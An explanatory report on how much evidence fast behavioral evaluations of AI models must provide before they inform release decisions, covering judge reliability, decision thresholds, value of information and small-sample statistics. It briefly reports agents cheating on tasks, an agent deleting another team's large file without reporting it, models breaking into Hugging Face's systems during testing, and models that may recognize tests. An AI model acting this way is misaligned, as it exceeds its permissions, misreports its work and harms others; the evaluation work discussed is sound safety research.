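# How much evidence a fast behavioral evaluation of an AI model needs before it should inform a decision

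## What fast behavioral evaluations are and which decisions wait for them

A behavioral evaluation tests an AI model by observing what it does in set scenarios rather than by examining its internal workings. Most of the models in question are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write replies. They can also act as agents, which run commands, edit files and use websites to carry out a task. No existing tool gives a full understanding of what happens inside a model, as Gekker, Segal and colleagues point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), so testers have to estimate what it can do from its behavior.

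A fast evaluation finishes in hours or days. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, tested research models with deliberately planted odd habits. It sent each model 200 user messages per habit and had every reply judged against six yes-or-no questions. The full evaluation of one family of 25 models took about 87.5 minutes and cost $92.50. A slow evaluation takes weeks or months, usually because it needs volunteers to try a task with and without the model's help, or experts to keep attacking the model's safeguards.

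### One evaluation from start to finish

Self-preferential bias is a model's tendency to favor itself when choosing among options. It matters whenever a company uses one model to grade the work of others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured this bias and three other behaviors in 16 models with Bloom, a free tool that automates most of the work. Anthropic says the four evaluations took "only a few days" to conceive, refine and generate.

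In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a researcher first describes the behavior and may add example conversations, and an AI agent expands this into a fuller account of what to look for. The tool then generates scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the tested model. For self-preferential bias, every scenario involves a judgment in which one option is tied to the model itself. The researcher reads a sample, finds that some scenarios miss the point, and adjusts. Reviewing and adjusting the scenarios is the most hands-on part of the process. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which compared 24 models, combined machine-written scenarios with hand-written ones based on documented incidents. People checked every machine-written scenario for realism and difficulty before including it.

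Next, the model attempts the scenarios. Each run is one attempt at one scenario and receives one grade. In Bloom, a second model simulates the user and any tool responses, and the conversation continues until the behavior appears or the turns run out. Anthropic did 100 runs per suite, with three suites for each model and behavior. With four behaviors, that comes to 1,200 conversations per model, which helps explain why testers complain about usage caps.

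A third model, the judge, reads each conversation and scores how strongly the behavior appears, from 1 to 10. The rate is the share of runs that score 7 or more. For self-preferential bias, the rate was 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.53 and 0.61 for most of OpenAI's GPT models.

How far to trust such a number depends a good deal on the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared 11 candidate judges with the human scores. The best judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 and the worst 0.23, where 1 would mean that the judge ranked the conversations in the same order as the humans. Government testers face the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to find cheating in the records of agents' reasoning and actions. It checked the monitor against cases that people had found by hand, but still treats the resulting rates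 as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The US standards agency, NIST, had people confirm every successful cheat that its own tool flagged, which removes false positives but doesn't find cheats the tool missed.

An evaluation that measures how often a model misbehaves needs a threshold before its result can be a pass or a fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, lists how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks: 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one failed run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using,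 and finished without reporting it. Whether an 8% rate of such behavior is acceptable depends on what the agent will be allowed to access. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute after the results are in does far more damage. The evaluation can then have a pass, meaning that it did not find the concerning behavior, or a fail, meaning that it did.

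When Anthropic's researchers changed settings of the self-preferential bias test, such as the length of the conversations, the rates changed but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. So a fast evaluation may be a better guide to which of two models is worse than to whether either model's rate is below a limit such as 5%. Release decisions usually depend on whether a model is below such a limit.

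### What slower tests add

Trials with human participants measure what people can do with a model, which no scripted scenario can show. Testers give one group the model and another group only the ordinary resources, set both the same task, and compare how far they get. This is the comparison needed if the fear is that the model will help an amateur make a weapon. But testers must recruit participants and wait while they work, and the company may have moved on to another model before the results arrive.

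Long attacks on safeguards, known as red teaming, have a different strength because the attackers learn. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and UK AISI invited the public to make 22 models misbehave in any of 44 specified ways. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times. In November 2026, Gray Swan ran a twelve-day contest with 4,508 participants, of whom only 1,179 succeeded even once. Relying on a handful of testers is therefore risky. In a random group of five participants, there is about a one in five chance that none succeeded, even with twelve days to try. The contest also shows that a crowd can put in a great deal of effort in less than two weeks, so whether an evaluation is fast or slow depends partly on money and organization.

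Fast tests are good at measuring how often a known behavior occurs in known situations, and they are easy to repeat on the next version of the model. Researchers can also use them to look for new problems. Petri, an earlier tool from Anthropic, lets a researcher test a hunch about a model with "only minutes of hands-on effort". Fast tests are much less good at showing what would happen outside the test. David Slater, whose company Armadin attacks systems with AI agents to find their weaknesses, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that current cyber tests measure "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities" and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Short tests also have trouble with behavior that needs time or interaction with other agents to develop. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until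 After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) names swarms of agents, very long tasks and models with memory.

More time does not solve every evaluation problem, though. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that people's misuse of a model may be easier to evaluate than harm a misaligned model causes on its own, which may prove intractable. A tester can play the part of a criminal, but it is much harder to set up a situation in which a model would act against its developers if it ever would, particularly when the model may recognize the situation as a test.

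### The decisions, and who takes them

Gekker and colleagues design a test by starting from the decision it will inform. In their example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow a model's deployment, and worries that software developers at power plants or waterworks could use it to attack their own workplaces. These developers already know how to program and how the plant works, so the test doesn't need to measure whether the model can teach them either. They lack the skill of moving from one machine to the next inside a network. The threshold for danger is therefore whether the model can do this without standard security software detecting it. A general score for "cyber ability" would leave the decision-maker to guess whether the model had reached that threshold.

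A result can lead to broadly five decisions. The developer can release the model, release it with safeguards such as filters, monitoring or a restricted list of customers, or hold it back. It can recall a model that is already out, which is feasible while the model runs on the developer's own computers but almost hopeless once people have downloaded copies. It can also order further tests, which often means holding the model in the meantime. The developer makes most of these decisions, and outside testers only supply evidence. Governments are involved where the law gives them the power to restrict a model or the means to test it themselves. Gekker and colleagues mention policymakers who test a model to see whether it needs stricter access controls.

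Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, itself an evaluator, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company's own staff are using the model. On that view, a company also needs evidence before it lets its engineers use a model, and annawang proposes that the law require at least ten days of testing first, possibly rising to 90. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would work as "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who found that access much narrower than the company had promised.

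For some years, low test scores made these decisions easier. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR says developers implicitly relied on those scores, since a model that could not pass a biology quiz was unlikely to help build a bioweapon. That argument no longer holds now that models do well on the tests. The Next Web (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as saying that evaluations designed to stay hard for years are now "saturated in months". Once a model is clearly capable of harm, the case for releasing it has to rest on how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, so a result of 0.8% or 8% begins to matter.

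### Why the tests are hurried

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. The following week, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from safety testers. Some said they now had far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single point of access with other testers, and its use is capped, so they soon hit the cap and cannot finish a large evaluation before the release date. Testers in that position may be unable to run Bloom's 1,200 conversations per model.

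Evaluations are also getting more expensive, because bigger tests use more computing power and harder tests need harder material. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a version of a well-known cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test. Investigating real events is expensive too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed the Hugging Face break-in, took three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

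The testers have an interest in longer testing periods and better access, and Axios does not report how many evaluations companies have cut short. But Chan, who had left METR by then, offered an explanation that doesn't assume ill will. Companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so the outsiders "have to stay on their good side", and he thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. A tester who insists on another month may not get access to the next model.

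### What a result is worth

A kitchen smoke alarm illustrates the terms needed to discuss what a fast evaluation can contribute. Suppose a fire breaks out on one evening in a thousand. That is the prior, the probability of danger before taking the alarm into account. The alarm sounds on 95 of every 100 evenings with a fire, and on 5 of every 100 without one because toast sets it off. Sounding when there is no fire is a false alarm, and staying silent during a fire is a false pass. With AI models, a false alarm is a safe model that fails the evaluation, and a false pass is a dangerous model that passes.

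The likelihood ratio combines the two kinds of error. It is the probability of a result if the danger is real, divided by the probability of the same result if there is none. When the alarm sounds, the ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Even with a ratio this high, the chance of a fire depends on how likely one was beforehand. Over a thousand evenings the household can expect one fire and about fifty false alarms from toast, so when the alarm sounds, the chance of a fire is only about 2%. Someone who already smelled smoke and thought a fire was as likely as not should be 95% sure after hearing the same alarm.

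Measuring how often an evaluation passes a dangerous model requires models already known to be dangerous, and evaluators have few of them. Gupta and colleagues instead used ordinary models with secret instructions to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished these from the uninstructed versions for nine of ten odd behaviors, and in the tenth case the uninstructed model turned out to have the behavior too. This is encouraging, but a model instructed to flatter is easier to catch than one that does harm rarely and unprompted, so the rate of false passes in the most important cases is still largely a guess.

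The probability doesn't settle what to do either. At a 2% chance of fire, it makes sense to check the kitchen, since checking takes almost no effort and a fire could destroy the house. It doesn't make sense to carry the furniture into the street. A company or government with a quick test result faces the same problem, with more at stake on both sides. Missing a danger can do great harm, while too strict a test keeps a useful model from people and, as Gekker and colleagues add, erodes the trust that evaluators will need when a danger is real. What must a quick result show before it should change what the company or government does?

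## How to calculate the evidence a decision needs

A quick result should change the decision when it moves the probability of danger across the decision threshold, the probability at which releasing the model and holding it back have the same expected loss. The amount of evidence needed depends on how likely the danger already seems and how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. A company can write down both before it runs any test.

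Take a company with two options, release or hold, and a model that is either dangerous or safe. Releasing a safe model and holding a dangerous one are correct decisions, so both count as a loss of zero. Let D be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, H the loss from holding a safe one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected loss from releasing is p × D, and the expected loss from holding is (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

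p ÷ (1 − p) = H ÷ D

The left-hand side is the probability of danger written as odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The threshold odds are therefore the loss from holding a safe model divided by the loss from releasing a dangerous one.

A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. This is Bayes' rule, the same arithmetic that turned the smoke alarm's ratio of 19 into a 2% chance of fire. To bring the odds exactly to the threshold, a result needs

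required likelihood ratio = threshold odds ÷ prior odds

If the company would hold the model without a test, a pass must have a likelihood ratio below this figure to justify release. If the company would release the model without a test, a fail must have a ratio above it to justify holding.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company judges that its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost $100 million, and holding back a safe one would cost $5 million. The $100 million should include harm to people outside the company, or the calculation will favor release too much.

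Releasing the model untested has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while holding it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The company should therefore hold the model, even though it is probably safe. Release becomes the better choice only if the odds that the model is unsafe fall below 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05, a probability of 4.8%.

Dividing the threshold odds of 0.05 by the prior odds of 0.11 gives a required likelihood ratio of 0.45, so a pass justifies release only if a dangerous model is less than 45% as likely to pass as a safe one. Dividing the two expected losses, 4.5 ÷ 10, gives the same figure more quickly.

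Suppose two fast tests each raise a false alarm on 10% of safe models, but the stronger test catches 80% of dangerous models and the weaker one catches 50%. Among 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. With the stronger test, 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22, well below 0.45, so the company should release the model if it passes. With the weaker test, 50 dangerous models and 810 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56, above 0.45, so the company should keep holding the model even if it passes.

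The table below splits the expected loss of each action by test result. For example, the entry for releasing after a pass on the stronger test is the 2% chance that the model is dangerous and passes, multiplied by 100.

| Result | Stronger test: release | Stronger test: hold | Weaker test: release | Weaker test: hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2.00 | 4.05 | 5.00 | 4.05 |
| Fail | 8.00 | 0.45 | 5.00 | 0.45 |
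| Total | 10.00 | 4.50 | 10.00 | 4.50 |

With the stronger test, the company releases after a pass and holds after a fail. Its expected loss is 2.00 + 0.45 = 2.45 instead of 4.50, so the value of information is 2.05. With the weaker test, holding is better in both rows, so the expected loss stays at 4.50 and the value of information is 0.

A pass on the weaker test cuts the probability of danger from 10% to 5.8%, and a fail raises it to 36%, but the company would hold the model either way. If it released the model after a pass, its expected loss would be 5.00 + 0.45 = 5.45, which is higher than if it had never run the test.

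For this company, a test with 10% false alarms has a value of 4.05 minus 0.1 for each percentage point of dangerous models it misses, with a floor of zero. So the test has to catch nearly 60% of dangerous models to have any value. The weaker test would have no value even with no false alarms, because a dangerous model would be 50% as likely to pass as a safe one, and the company needs that figure to be below 45%.

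### The most a test can be worth

A test that was always right would let the company release every safe model and hold every dangerous one. It would remove the whole expected loss of 4.5, so it would be worth 4.5. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. Any real test is worth less, so if an evaluation would cost more than 4.5, including the cost of any delay, the company can turn it down without knowing its error rates.

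The 2.05 for the stronger test is its expected value of sample information, which is the value of an actual, imperfect test. To calculate it, the company must work out in advance what it would do after each possible result. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out this kind of analysis in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. A few years later, the engineer Ronald Howard argued that the value of information cannot be measured from probabilities alone, because the same reduction in uncertainty may matter greatly for one decision and not at all for another. For example, a pass on the weaker test nearly halves the probability of danger but has no value here because it would not change the company's decision, although it would be decisive for a company whose threshold was 7%.

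In a lecture at MIT, Richard de Neufville tells his students to be doubtful of any test that costs more than half the value of perfect information, because real tests are far from perfect. He admits he can't document the rule. In the running example, it would cap spending at 2.25, which happens to be close to what the stronger test is worth.

A test's value also depends on the decision it informs. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, considers an AI agent that issues refunds to customers on its own. A company could run the agent in "shadow mode", recording its decisions without paying any refunds. This would show how often the agent makes mistakes, which may help the company decide what the agent can do in its next trial. But it has no value for deciding whether the agent is profitable, because it doesn't show whether the agent saves money.

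### A price for further testing

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) uses the value of perfect information to decide how much more testing to do on a real neural network for detecting defects in X-ray images of welds. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle of British safety regulation under which operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit.

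The operator can have a person inspect every image at £350 each, rely on the network alone, or have a person check only the images that the network classifies as showing one of the two most serious defects. The network classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. The cheapest option depends on which defect, if any, the weld has, because some defects are much more expensive to miss than others.

The most expensive defect is "lack of penetration", where the weld metal doesn't reach all the way through the joint. For welds with this defect, human inspection and repair cost £3,350 per image, while the network's expected cost is £4,502. The network found all 60 such defects in the test set, but 60 successes don't rule out an occasional miss, and the researchers still estimated about a 1 in 64 chance that the network would call such a weld sound. Since a resulting failure would cost around £97,500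 on average, that chance adds roughly £1,500 to the expected cost per image. If further testing showed that the miss rate was below about 0.4%, the network would become the cheaper option.

Di Francesco and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge of the network's reliability is worth up to £5,107 for 100 images of such welds, so an operator should refuse any higher quote for further tests. For undamaged welds, the same knowledge is worth nothing. The network made mistakes on these too, 5 in 77, but the mixed option was already the cheapest and the researchers did not expect any finding to change that. They conclude that testing should go where it can improve a decision and "not necessarily where model uncertainty is greatest".

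The study overstates how well human inspection works because it assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. It also calculates a separate value for each type of defect. Nobody knows what is wrong with a weld before inspecting it, so an operator would have to weight these values by how common each defect is.

### When free evidence helps and when it can hurt

If the weaker test is free, running it won't make a company's decision worse in expectation, as long as the company uses the result well. The statistician I. J. Good proved this for free evidence in general in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle Good was trying to solve. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chance of winning from the jockey alone or from everything they know. On one philosophical view, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, and the puzzle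 is why it is better to bet on the second. Frank Ramsey had sketched much the same answer as Good in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

Without a test, the company has to choose one column of the table of expected losses and accept its total. With a test, it can choose the smaller entry in each row. The sum of these entries can never exceed the smaller of the two column totals, and it equals that total only if the same action is best in every row. The same argument applies to any number of actions and results.

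In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the assumptions behind the proof of Good's theorem. One is that the test doesn't alter the thing it tests. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for a crucial moment and lights it beforehand to make sure it works. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker will update correctly on the result and then choose the best action, and knows this in advance. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's general conclusion "clearly false" and then examines what the proof presupposes.

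AI evaluations can violate these assumptions. Running one takes time and money, and occasionally the test itself does damage, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The assumption about updating may be the easiest to violate without noticing. Suppose the model passes the weaker test, run by the company's own staff, and then passes a very similar test run by an outside group. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 0.31, the chance of danger falls to 3.3%, and the company should release the model. But if the second test repeats the first one's scenarios and misses the same problems, the second pass adds no evidence. The chance of danger is still 5.8%, so the company should hold the model, but it will release it if it counts the same evidence twice.

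*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this error in people who take advice from an AI system, such as doctors who don't realize that its recommendation already reflects test results they have seen. The paper shows that informative advice can worsen a person's decisions if it overlaps with what they already know and they treat it as independent. It also separates the value a signal has alone from the value it adds to existing knowledge, and only the second matters to someone who already has evidence. A company's prior should therefore include everything it knew before the test, and the likelihood ratio should reflect only what the test adds.

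### Ranking tests without agreeing on the losses

People who disagree about the losses can sometimes still agree on which test is better. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if it lets every decision-maker do at least as well, whatever their losses. For two possible states, such as dangerous and safe, he proved that this holds exactly when someone could reproduce the results of the worse experiment by adding random noise to the results of the better one.

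The stronger test beats the weaker one in this sense. Suppose we randomly changed 39% of the stronger test's fails to passes and 4% of its passes to fails. The altered results would flag 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the same rates as the weaker test. So nobody should prefer the weaker test at the same price, whatever their prior or losses.

Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. Blackwell (1953) observes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that with only two states, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, here false alarms and false passes. Suppose a more sensitive test catches 95% of dangerous models but also fails 40% of safe ones. In the running example, where releasing a dangerous model costs 100, this test is worth 2.20, slightly more than the stronger test's 2.05. If that cost were 50, the sensitive test would be worth 2.45 and the stronger test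 3.05. If it were 200, they would be worth 1.70 and 0.05. A company therefore can't decide whether to use a test from a single "accuracy" score, because the right trade-off between the two errors depends on what each error costs.

### Why a little testing can be worth nothing

The informative but worthless test in the example illustrates a more general result. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If larger amounts are useful, then over some range each additional amount must be worth more than the last, whereas with most goods the first unit is worth the most.

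When a decision has a limited number of options, each option is best over a range of probabilities. In the running example, holding is best whenever the chance of danger is above 4.8%. If evidence can only move the company's estimate from 10% to 9% or 11%, holding remains best either way, so the evidence is worth nothing. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information has zero value exactly when an action that was best beforehand remains best after every possible result.

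*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions of the original theorem. There are finitely many possible states and results, and the probability of each result changes smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. There is also a best decision that changes continuously with the amount of information and, when there is no information, is the same whatever the result. This last condition rules out a decision-maker who starts out indifferent between actions and switches from one to another on the slightest evidence.

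Small purchases of information therefore make little sense. Chade and Schlee note that, in theory, people buy either a substantial amount of information or none, and tend to specialize in producing it. Suppose the company in the running example can run several copies of the weaker test with independent errors. The first is worth nothing. A second brings the total value to about 1.1, because two passes together justify release, and a third adds another 0.9. A company that divides a small testing budget equally among ten worries may get ten results that can't change a decision, when spending the same money on one or two of those worries could have produced results that can.

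These conditions don't always hold. A company that starts exactly at the threshold has no preferred action, so any evidence helps it choose. Some decisions are also about how much to do, rather than whether to do it. De Lara and Gossner give the example of a customer who can insure a valuable against total loss. A customer who thinks the chance of loss is below about 33% buys no insurance, and a little information is worth nothing to them. A customer above that point can adjust the amount of cover, so a little information is worth something, though not much. A company that can vary how many customers get access to a model is closer to this second customer than a company that can only release the model or hold it back.

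Another exception, which matters more for fast evaluations, is evidence that comes from rare, striking events. De Lara and Gossner consider an observer who watches for such an event over a short period. Usually nothing happens, and the observer's belief barely changes. But if a single event would change the decision, even a brief period of watching has value in proportion to its length.

A brief test can justify stopping a release even when it is far too weak to justify allowing one. Suppose the prior is 2% and the company would release the model by default. The test catches only 5% of dangerous models but flags just one safe model in a thousand. A fail raises the chance of danger to about 50% and stops the release, which makes the test worth roughly 0.1, possibly more than it costs. The same test is worth nothing to the company with a 10% prior, which would hold the model by default, because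 a pass is 95% as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one and so can't justify release.

Part of the Radner-Stiglitz result also depends on how one measures an amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the evidence can be expected to move beliefs, and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful evidence of that amount. Even a very small amount then has positive marginal value, because the best evidence of that amount gives a small chance of a large change in belief. In the running example, evidence that is sure to move the probability from 10% to either 9% or 11% is worth nothing, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of learning the truth is worth 0.045, a hundredth of the value of perfect information. Whitmeyer also shows that if the decision-maker instead gets the least useful evidence of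 a given amount, a small amount is almost always worthless. Testers can rarely choose their evidence this freely, but when they can, a scenario that might produce a decisive result is usually a better use of an hour than one that will shift everyone's opinion slightly.

### When the prior and the losses are guesses

Nobody knows the true prior or how much worse one mistake is than the other. The 10% and the factor of 20 are made up, so the calculation is less precise than it looks. The best response is to vary both numbers and see how the results change. The table below does this for the three tests, keeping the loss from holding a safe model at 5.

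| Prior | Loss from releasing a dangerous model | Best action without a test | Value of perfect information | Stronger test | Weaker test | Jumpy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Hold | 4.50 | 2.05 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 2% | 100 | Release | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 5% | 100 | Hold | 4.75 | 3.28 | 1.78 | 2.60 |
| 20% | 100 | Hold | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 50 | Hold | 4.50 | 3.05 | 1.55 | 2.45 |
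| 10% | 200 | Hold | 4.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.70 |

Several conclusions change under different assumptions. The weaker test has some value if the prior is 5% or 2%, and at 2% its value comes from stopping releases instead of permitting them. The stronger test loses almost all its value if the loss from a dangerous release doubles, and all of it at a prior of 20%. Whether the stronger test is worth more than the jumpy one depends on the row. The stronger test is never worth less than the weaker one, as Blackwell's result guarantees.

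A company often needs to know only the range of priors for which a conclusion holds. With the original losses, the stronger test can change the decision for any prior between about 0.6% and 18%, and the weaker test for any prior between about 1% and 8.3%. A company doesn't need to know whether its prior is 9% or 15% to see that a pass on the weaker test doesn't justify release. If a company accepts these losses and releases a model because it passed the weaker test, it must believe that the prior was below about 8.3%, and others can ask it to justify that belief.

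Disagreement about the prior matters less when the evidence is strong. Suppose one executive puts the prior at 5% and another at 15%. After a pass on the stronger test, their estimates are 1.2% and 3.8%. Both are below the threshold, so they agree to release the model. After a fail, they agree to hold it. A pass on the weaker test leaves them at 2.8% and 8.9%, on opposite sides of the threshold, so they still disagree about whether to release it.

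The losses are harder to agree on, particularly when the feared harm is a catastrophe. If releasing a dangerous model is a thousand times as bad as holding a safe one, the required likelihood ratio at a 10% prior is 0.009. A test with a 10% false alarm rate would have to miss fewer than about 0.8% of dangerous models before a pass justified release. Someone who holds that view can accept the method and still conclude that no fast evaluation available today is likely to be good enough, while someone who thinks the ratio is 10 to 1 can accept the weaker test. Because they disagree about the harm, a better test will settle whether to release the model only if it is good enough for both of them.

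Uncertainty about a number is easier to handle than disagreement about it, because a single choice between releasing and holding depends only on the average. A person who thinks 5% and 15% are equally plausible priors can use 10%. Di Francesco and colleagues similarly averaged the cost of a weld failure, assuming that about three-quarters of failures would be minor, at around £50,000, and the rest severe, at an average of £240,000. Severe failures account for more than 60% of the overall average, so leaving them out because they are hard to estimate would have badly understated the cost.

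The same rule applies to the test's error rates, including the share of dangerous models it catches, which is poorly known. If the company thinks the stronger test is equally likely to catch 80% or 40% of dangerous models, it should use the average, 60%, in its calculation. This lowers the test's value from 2.05 to 0.05.

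## What a given number of runs can show

The stronger test in the running example catches 80% of dangerous models, and the weaker one catches 50%. The number of runs alone can account for that difference. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 2% of runs, and one such run is enough to fail the evaluation. An evaluation with 80 runs would catch about 80% of dangerous models, and one with 34 runs would catch about half. But if a dangerous model misbehaves only once in 10,000 runs, 80 runs would catch fewer than 1% of them. So a company can't say how much evidence a pass provides until it has said what rate of misbehavior would make the model dangerous.

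### Three questions about a behavior

Testers may want to know whether a model can do something at all, how often it does it, or whether it never does it. These questions need very different amounts of evidence.

One success, such as an agent breaking out of a test network once in 100 attempts, is enough to show that a model can do something, once someone has confirmed that the success wasn't a grader's mistake. A lack of successes is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who can make 100 attempts with it is almost certain to succeed at least once.

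Estimating how often a model does something takes many runs, and the estimate always has a margin of error. That margin matters most when the rate is close to the limit the company has set.

No number of clean runs can show that a model never does something, because a model that does it rarely enough could still pass them all. For example, a model that fails once in 6,000 runs on average has a 95% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. A developer who wants to say "never" needs another kind of argument, such as that the model has no access to the tools it would need.

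### What clean runs rule out

Clean runs can still put a limit on the failure rate. Let p be the failure rate and n the number of runs, and assume for now that the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper limit, we look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

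p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model doesn't fail in any of n runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 3% after the 100 runs of a single Bloom suite. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and with two it rises to 6.3 ÷ n. The rule assumes that the testers fixed the number of runs in advance and didn't stop early because they liked the results.

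The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean result. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on the prior. Someone who began by thinking that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely would be about 95% sure after the test that the rate was below 1%, but hardly anyone starts with that belief about serious misbehavior.

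The likelihood ratio is more useful for a decision. A model that never misbehaves always gives a clean result, so the ratio for n clean runs is (1 − p)^n.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Likelihood ratio against a rate of 2% | Against 1 in 1,000 | Against 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
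| 3,000 | 0.1% | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |

In the running example, the company starts with a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. If a dangerous model misbehaves in 2% of runs, 300 runs without misbehavior cut that chance to about 0.03%. If a dangerous model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, the same result only cuts the chance to 9.7%. Such a model would misbehave about 100 times a day across a million daily conversations. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether the misbehavior is, for example, a rude reply or a working recipe for a nerve agent.

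The company needs a likelihood ratio below 0.45 to release the model. If a dangerous model fails at rate p, that takes about 0.8 ÷ p clean runs, which is 40 runs for a rate of 2% and 8,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the company thinks a dangerous model is equally likely to have either rate, it should average the two ratios. After 300 clean runs the average is 0.49, so the company should still not release the model. It would need about 1,050 clean runs to justify release, even though the first few hundred nearly rule out the 2% rate.

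### Intervals for small samples

When some runs do fail, testers usually report the observed failure rate r with an interval around it. The usual 95% interval is r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for n runs is √(r(1 − r) ÷ n). Miller (2024) recommends this approach in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and asks testers to report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

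Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual interval works with thousands of examples but often fails with fewer than a few hundred. With no failures, r and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width. With one failure in 20 runs, the interval extends below zero. The table compares the usual interval with three alternatives.

| Failures | Usual normal interval | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Clopper-Pearson |
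|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 16.1% | 0.1 to 16.1% | 0 to 16.8% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6 to 14.6% | 0.9 to 23.6% | 1.2 to 23.8% | 0.1 to 24.9% |
| 0 of 300 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 1.3% | 0.0 to 1.2% | 0 to 1.2% |
| 3 of 300 | −0.1 to 2.1% | 0.3 to 2.9% | 0.4 to 2.9% | 0.2 to 2.9% |

The upper limits for 300 clean runs are a little above the 1% given by the rule of three because these intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

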